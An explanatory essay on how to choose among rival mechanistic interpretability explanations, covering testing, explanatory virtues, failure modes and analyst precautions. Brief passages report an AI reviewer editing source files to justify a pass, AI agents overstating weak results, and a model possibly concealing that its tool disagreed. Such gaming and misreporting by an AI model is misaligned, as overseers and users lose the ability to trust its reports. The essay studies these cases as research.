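*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) combines the two accounts. It keeps the matrices but proposes that the neurons use a small set of directions that the matrices only rearrange. For five objects, these directions can be the corners of a four-dimensional figure. Knowing where a permutation sends one corner is equivalent to knowing which coset the permutation belongs to.

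The researchers tested this account by using it to prove that a trained network is accurate. Anyone can establish a network's accuracy by running all 14,400 pairs, but that explains nothing. A good explanation should make the proof shorter, as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the smallest lead that its right answer has over any other answer.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
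4. Count the pairs for which some of the lead must remain. The real network is certain to be right on all of them.

As an invented example, suppose that the right answer always leads by 10 in the idealised network, and that the real network could reduce this lead by at most 7 on 90% of pairs. The real network's accuracy must then be at least 90%. The idealised network in the combined account is so symmetrical that checking one pair establishes its accuracy on all pairs.

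The combined account gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks. In one example, it guaranteed 100% accuracy for a network where the coset account guaranteed 0%. The coset account described that network too loosely to guarantee even one correct answer, but this does not mean that the network was inaccurate or that its neurons ignored cosets.

This test is hard to pass with an appealing but vague explanation, because the analyst has to turn the explanation into numbers. An explanation may fail because the network does something else or because the calculation in step 3 is too pessimistic. Passing does not rule out a rival, because another explanation might support an equally strong guarantee.

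### Plausibility or weak tests

Judging by the reasons the researchers give, the problem was mostly weak tests. Nanda and colleagues worked out the clock algorithm from regular patterns they noticed in the network, rather than starting with the algorithm and looking for it. They described the patterns as "unlikely to occur by chance", but ruling out chance was not enough to establish the clock algorithm, because the pizza algorithm also produces regular patterns.

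Plausibility is more likely to have influenced the matrix account. Chughtai and colleagues thank two people for "a conversation at a party that sparked this project", and credit one of them with the core idea of the algorithm. The idea was mathematically attractive because it made the clock one case of a general method. They tested it mostly with the kinds of evidence used for the clock, so their tests had the same weakness. But they also reported results they did not expect, and wrote that they had wrongly predicted networks would prefer simpler matrices.

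Stander and colleagues began from the same observation, that activations matched particular sets of matrices. They later wrote, "The facts we had observed were incontrovertible, but their reason was unclear." They found the cosets only after closely examining individual neurons' inputs, and became confident only after the interventions. They thank Nanda, who co-authored both the clock and matrix accounts, for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence, which does not suggest that Nanda was protecting a favoured hypothesis.

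The first tests of the matrix account were weak, which is enough to explain why it passed them. Plausibility may still have influenced which accounts the researchers thought of first, and so which tests they designed. The publications do not record which rival accounts the researchers considered and dropped, so readers cannot tell whether it did.

In the later work, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that interpreting large models "becomes dire" if similar networks do not learn similar mechanisms, so they had a reason to welcome evidence that clocks and pizzas are the same. That does not make their conclusion wrong, but it is a reason to check it against the measure on which the two types of network still differ most.

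## When plausibility is a fair reason, and what to report

Researchers could test the matrix and coset accounts of the permutation networks against each other because they found an intervention for which the two predicted different results. Sometimes nobody can think of such an intervention, or running it would require too many resources, and several hypotheses pass every available test. The analyst then has to choose the most plausible one or decline to choose.

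### Inference to the best explanation

Scientists often accept the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. The philosopher Gilbert Harman named this "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. Before accepting a hypothesis, one must "be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses", a demanding condition that *Inferring and Explaining* quotes from Harman. He expected people to compare hypotheses by asking which is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and which explains more.

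*Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be right but explains almost nothing. Similarly, GPT-2 small surely has a tendency to pick the right name in the sentence about Mary and John, but the three-step algorithm would explain much more if it were true.

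Lipton argues that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. One of Lipton's examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who noticed that almost all cases of childbed fever occurred in one of a hospital's two maternity wards. This counted against any cause that affected both wards equally. Medical students went straight from autopsies to examine women in the first ward only, so Semmelweis inferred that they were infecting the women. After the students began disinfecting their hands, the fever subsided there. Patching relies on similar reasoning, because researchers change one thing and look for what accounts for the difference in the output.

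In this example, the lovelier explanation also had better evidence. Critics therefore argue that the evidence alone justifies choosing it and that loveliness adds nothing. For instance, a precise prediction is less likely to come true by chance, so probability theory already gives a hypothesis more credit when such a prediction succeeds.

An analyst can still use plausibility to set a prior probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes Lipton's later proposal that people should use explanatory considerations to set prior probabilities. An analyst who does this has to count plausibility before the test and not again afterward, to avoid the double updating described earlier.

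Experiments on how well this works for people have had mixed results. The encyclopedia describes studies in which participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations judged probabilities more accurately. In other studies, people grossly overrated the probability of simple explanations, and being able to think of an explanation for a possible event made them overestimate its chances.

The best explanation on a list may still be what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". An analyst can add "something else" to the list, although no testable predictions follow from it. Suppose the favourite starts at 50%, its only named rival at 20% and "something else" at 30%. If a test rules out the rival without changing the relative odds of the other two, confidence in the favourite rises to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, not 100%.

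### Whether intuition carries over to trained networks

An analyst's list may consist mostly of programs a person would write. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", and that they often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms networks learn, which they consider a conjecture. But people might be able to understand an algorithm they would never have guessed, such as the pizza method for modular addition.

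A prior based on other trained networks is therefore easier to defend than one based on programming. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues describe a study that found consistent high-level mechanisms across model sizes and stages of training. They also note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training, so there may be few earlier findings on which to base a prior.

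Agreement with earlier findings is weaker evidence when the studies share a weakness. Suppose two studies each provide a likelihood ratio of 3 for the same mechanism. The combined ratio is 9 if their evidence is independent, but still 3 if the second study used the same method and was bound to repeat any error in the first. The clock and matrix accounts resembled each other, but their tests had the same weakness.

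How simple an explanation is depends on what we count. Specifying three features from a set of a million takes about 3 × log₂(1,000,000), or 60 bits, while specifying four features from a set of a thousand takes about 4 × log₂(1,000), or 40 bits. The first explanation is therefore simpler if we count features, but the second is simpler if we count bits. A computation that is simple for a network may also be complicated for a person. For example, adding numbers as angles on a circle suits a network's weights, but a person working on paper would find it easier to add digits and carry.

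### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, try to make such preferences explicit. They collect explanatory virtues, which are properties that should make an explanation more likely to be true. Their motivating case is the pair of conflicting accounts of the permutation networks. These are the main virtues:

| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed results probable |
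| Precision | It predicts a narrow range of results |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for several results together better than one at a time |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | It needs few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts results that were not available when the analyst devised it |
| Falsifiability | Some possible result would count against it |
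| Hard to vary | Small changes to it make it worse |
| Lawfulness | It draws on general principles about neural networks |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat falsifiability as a requirement, along with a step-by-step causal account. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations that meet these requirements. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

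log(probability of the observed results) − complexity

Suppose an analyst adds an exception to the repeated-name rule to account for sentences in which both names occur twice. If the exception raises the probability of a result from 0.25 to 1, it saves 2 bits in describing that result. If the exception itself takes 10 bits to describe, it is not worth adding for one such result, but it is worth adding for ten independent ones, where it saves 20 bits.

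This formula penalises an analyst who keeps patching a favourite hypothesis. The result still depends on how the analyst measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has no settled measure of simplicity. They rely on the philosophy of science for the claim that these virtues indicate truth.

Several of the virtues also have more to do with evidence than with taste. An explanation is fruitful, for instance, if it succeeds on new data. Lipton notes that philosophers have used inference to the best explanation to argue that a correct prediction should count for more than a result the hypothesis was built to fit.

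Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit explanations do badly on unification, because researchers usually explain each circuit separately and seldom derive general laws. Sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, because an analyst can freely change features that have little effect on the network's output. The approach that fares best uses an explanation to prove a guarantee about a network's accuracy, as researchers did for the permutation networks. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

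### The case for looking first

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn defend relying more on judgement, because a young field doesn't yet know which hypotheses to test. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Using a single number to choose between two hypotheses works well only if one of them is probably right.

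They also warn that a single number can hide important details. When their team tried a new way of training sparse autoencoders, the summary statistics looked promising until the team examined the features.

Olah and Jermyn decide which observations to trust by looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the measuring method. Their main example is the first sight of cells under a microscope, which were clearly real even if the observer had looked at hundreds of dull samples first. They exclude some attribution maps because most of the detail in those maps comes from the original image. They admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work.

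This is a good argument for taking striking patterns seriously, but a pattern can be real without showing which mechanism produced it. For example, the regular waves were consistent with both the clock and the pizza algorithm.

### When prediction is enough

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts a version of this view and treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a specific set of questions about the network. Once researchers have chosen the questions, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and how to measure error, finding the best explanation becomes an objective problem.

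This removes the need to choose between rival explanations that give the same answers to all the chosen questions. Suppose a developer's product only processes sentences in which the repeated name is also the last one. The repeated-name rule and the last-name rule give matching predictions for every such sentence, so the developer can use either.

The need returns when someone uses the explanation outside the original questions. Biderman and colleagues argue that prediction and intervention are necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding, because a curve fitted to past training runs can predict the next run without explaining anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that an explanation can do well on a practical benchmark by chance, so pragmatists need baselines and margins of error too.

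Claims about a model's intentions are a hard case. When Claude Opus 4.6 didn't mention that its tool had returned a different answer, it might have planned to mislead the user or only have registered the conflict. Both accounts fit the reply, but they could imply different behavior if the user asked whether the tool agreed, or if the model could gain something by hiding the result. A pragmatist can add those situations to the list of questions, which makes the accounts easier to test. An auditor who leaves them out has no pragmatic reason to prefer the milder account, and may want to know whether the model formed a plan at all. Finding out requires evidence that the explanation matches the network's intermediate steps, not only its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the match between intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness.

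### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, the settings or chance | Resampling the sentences changes the circuit | More data, margins of error and corrections for multiple tests |
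| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | An analyst considers only circles, but the network arranges numbers along lines | Report the remaining error and consider other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Many circuits compute XOR in the same small network | Ask new questions, or report all the surviving explanations |
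| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measurement concerns something other than the claim | A classifier can read sentiment from a layer, and the analyst concludes that the network computes it there | Narrow the claim and compare with a suitable baseline |

Plausibility can't fix the third failure when the rival explanations are equally plausible. The paper shows this with a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone gives the right answer when the other is set to zero. The two one-unit circuits are equally small, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so a general preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other.

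A different intervention, setting a unit to 1 when the input is 0, distinguishes between the circuits. If the analyst sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. An analyst who has not run these tests should report that either unit is enough, rather than pick one.

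A researcher who declines to choose an explanation can still draw a weaker conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule of inferring only that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others on the list.

### A procedure for the analyst

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that authors state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should also report how much error remains, how uncertain the result is, how it compares with a null baseline and which alternatives they could not exclude, and say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Researchers who follow these recommendations can still choose questions that suit a favourite explanation, but they would have to disclose the choice.

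An analyst can add precautions before and during the work:

1. **Name the rivals.** Include at least one that seems unlikely, and leave some probability for "something else".
2. **State what would refute the favourite.** Record the prediction, the threshold and the rule for stopping before seeing the results.
3. **Separate discovery from confirmation.** Find the hypothesis with one set of data and test it on another.
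4. **Run a null baseline.** Use the whole analysis, including any search for the best component.
5. **Hide the expected answer.** Have someone label the components or examples without knowing the hypothesis or which items are controls.
6. **Try the method on a planted mechanism.** Build or train a network to use a known algorithm, and check whether the method finds it and rejects its rivals.
7. **Disclose the settings tried.** Include those that gave unwelcome or unusable results.

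Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, give a statistical reason for the third step. Picking the inputs with the largest measured effects makes those effects look larger than they are. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a behaviour, but sampling noise gives each measured effect a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The largest of 144 independent measurements would average about 2.6 points, but the same head's measured effect on new data would average zero.

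They also show why looking at such results is a poor way to judge them. A photograph contained two impalas, and a popular explanation method highlighted the one on the left. When the researchers replaced that animal with generated background, the network's probability for "impala" fell only from 0.904 to 0.898. Replacing the one on the right lowered it to 0.307. A person looking at the highlighted animal would have had no reason to suspect an error, since either impala is a sensible reason to answer "impala".

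### What these precautions have found

Interpretability researchers have used all seven precautions in some form. The studies described earlier include these examples:

| Precaution | How researchers used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the rivals | An AI agent listed several hypotheses in each round | It did not consistently do better than a simpler system |
| State what would refute the favourite | Mahale fixed the plan and thresholds before the main analysis | The plan worked, but its rule for circuit size excluded more than half of the analyses |
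| Separate the data | Researchers tested a flexible map on names it had not seen | The map stopped working on an untrained model |
| Hide the answer | Annotators did not know how researchers had chosen sentences for BERT neurons | They saw patterns for random directions as often as for neurons |
| Plant a mechanism | Researchers gave sparse autoencoders artificial data with known features | Most designs recovered few of them |
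| Disclose the settings | Mahale reported results from thousands of combinations | Most pairs of resulting statements disagreed |

Most of these examples show only what a check revealed in one study. Measuring how much more often analysts reach the right answer when they use a check would require comparing them with analysts who don't.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports two further experiments with null baselines. In the first, simple classifiers predicted words' parts of speech from every layer of BERT. They did significantly better than on randomised networks only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the word embeddings.

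The second experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. A linear predictor explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the word embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through randomised layers. It did clearly better using the trained model's last layers than using the randomised ones. This comparison supported the claim that the model learns something about geography, but much of the apparent effect was already present in the word embeddings.

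People usually design planted mechanisms, so these tend to be algorithms that people find intuitive. A method that always picked the most intuitive algorithm could score well on networks with planted mechanisms and still fail on ordinary ones. An analyst should therefore also plant an algorithm that nobody would guess, or train two networks to solve the same task in different ways.

### Reviewing the code as well as the story

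Readers can't check most of these precautions from a paper alone. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI reviewer that also reads and runs the code, and tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of these, half by replicating published work and half by studying open questions, and people wrote the other ten.

The reviewer checked whether the conclusions matched the evidence, whether the results could be reproduced and whether the findings held for new models or data. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of the conclusions. Human reviewers using the same checklists found 87 failures. The AI reviewer found 67 of these and 51 others. When Bai and colleagues gave it only the written report, or did not let it run the code, it agreed with the human reviewers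 much less often.

Some of the failures resemble confirmation bias. One agent, studying the indirect object task, wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the original performance and so slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published account. Another agent claimed that a circuit was important, although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. A third measured a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. The reviewer got 0.72 on the full data, so leaving out the other examples had not made the result look better.

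The counts need some caution. The AI reviewer ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which raises the total. Many of its disagreements with human reviewers over reproducibility concerned repeated code, which does not make a finding wrong. Only three people, all study authors, did the human reviews, with one person per project. In early runs, the AI reviewer sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

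Running the code can show that an analyst left out data or overstated a result, but it cannot reveal a rival that nobody tested.

### When to call an explanation established

Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, examines a similar gap in the humanities. The argument is conceptual and concerns interpretations written with generative AI, not the inner workings of networks. Jing imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every fact checks out, but the main causal claim merely repeats another scholar's without addressing the contrary evidence. Checking the citations and facts is valid, but it doesn't establish the interpretation.

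Jing uses the term "evaluation contract" for the conditions under which a check is valid, including its materials, its criteria and the conclusions it permits. Standing substitution occurs when someone treats a pass under those conditions as proof of a stronger claim without new evidence. An interpretability researcher would make this mistake by showing that a circuit preserves the logit difference on one set of sentences, then claiming that the circuit explains how the model identifies indirect objects in general.

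Jing proposes five public requirements, which are easy to apply to circuits. Readers should be able to return to the original data and claim, tell observations from inferences, and see what would count as failure. The authors should be able to revise or withdraw the explanation, and someone should be responsible for it. Jing acknowledges that meeting these requirements makes errors easier to find and correct but doesn't guarantee that the interpretation is true.

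### Costs and exploratory work

Some precautions take little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several null baselines need at most one run of the network, and that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. Other precautions take more work. Bai and colleagues' human reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, while the AI reviewer usually needed less than 30 minutes for projects by AI agents and about an hour for those by people. Hiding the expected answer requires a second person, and planting a mechanism may mean training a new network.

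Strict rules could also slow the search for new ideas. A researcher who must register a hypothesis before looking at a network can only test ideas that somebody already has, which is the problem Olah and Jermyn describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point and exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

An analyst can therefore explore one set of data freely, following hunches and changing methods, as long as they report the explanation as exploratory and describe roughly what they tried. The stricter steps can wait until someone wants to rely on the explanation, for example to decide whether a model is safe to release. By then the analyst has usually narrowed the search to a few hypotheses and components, so the tests take less work than they would have at the start.
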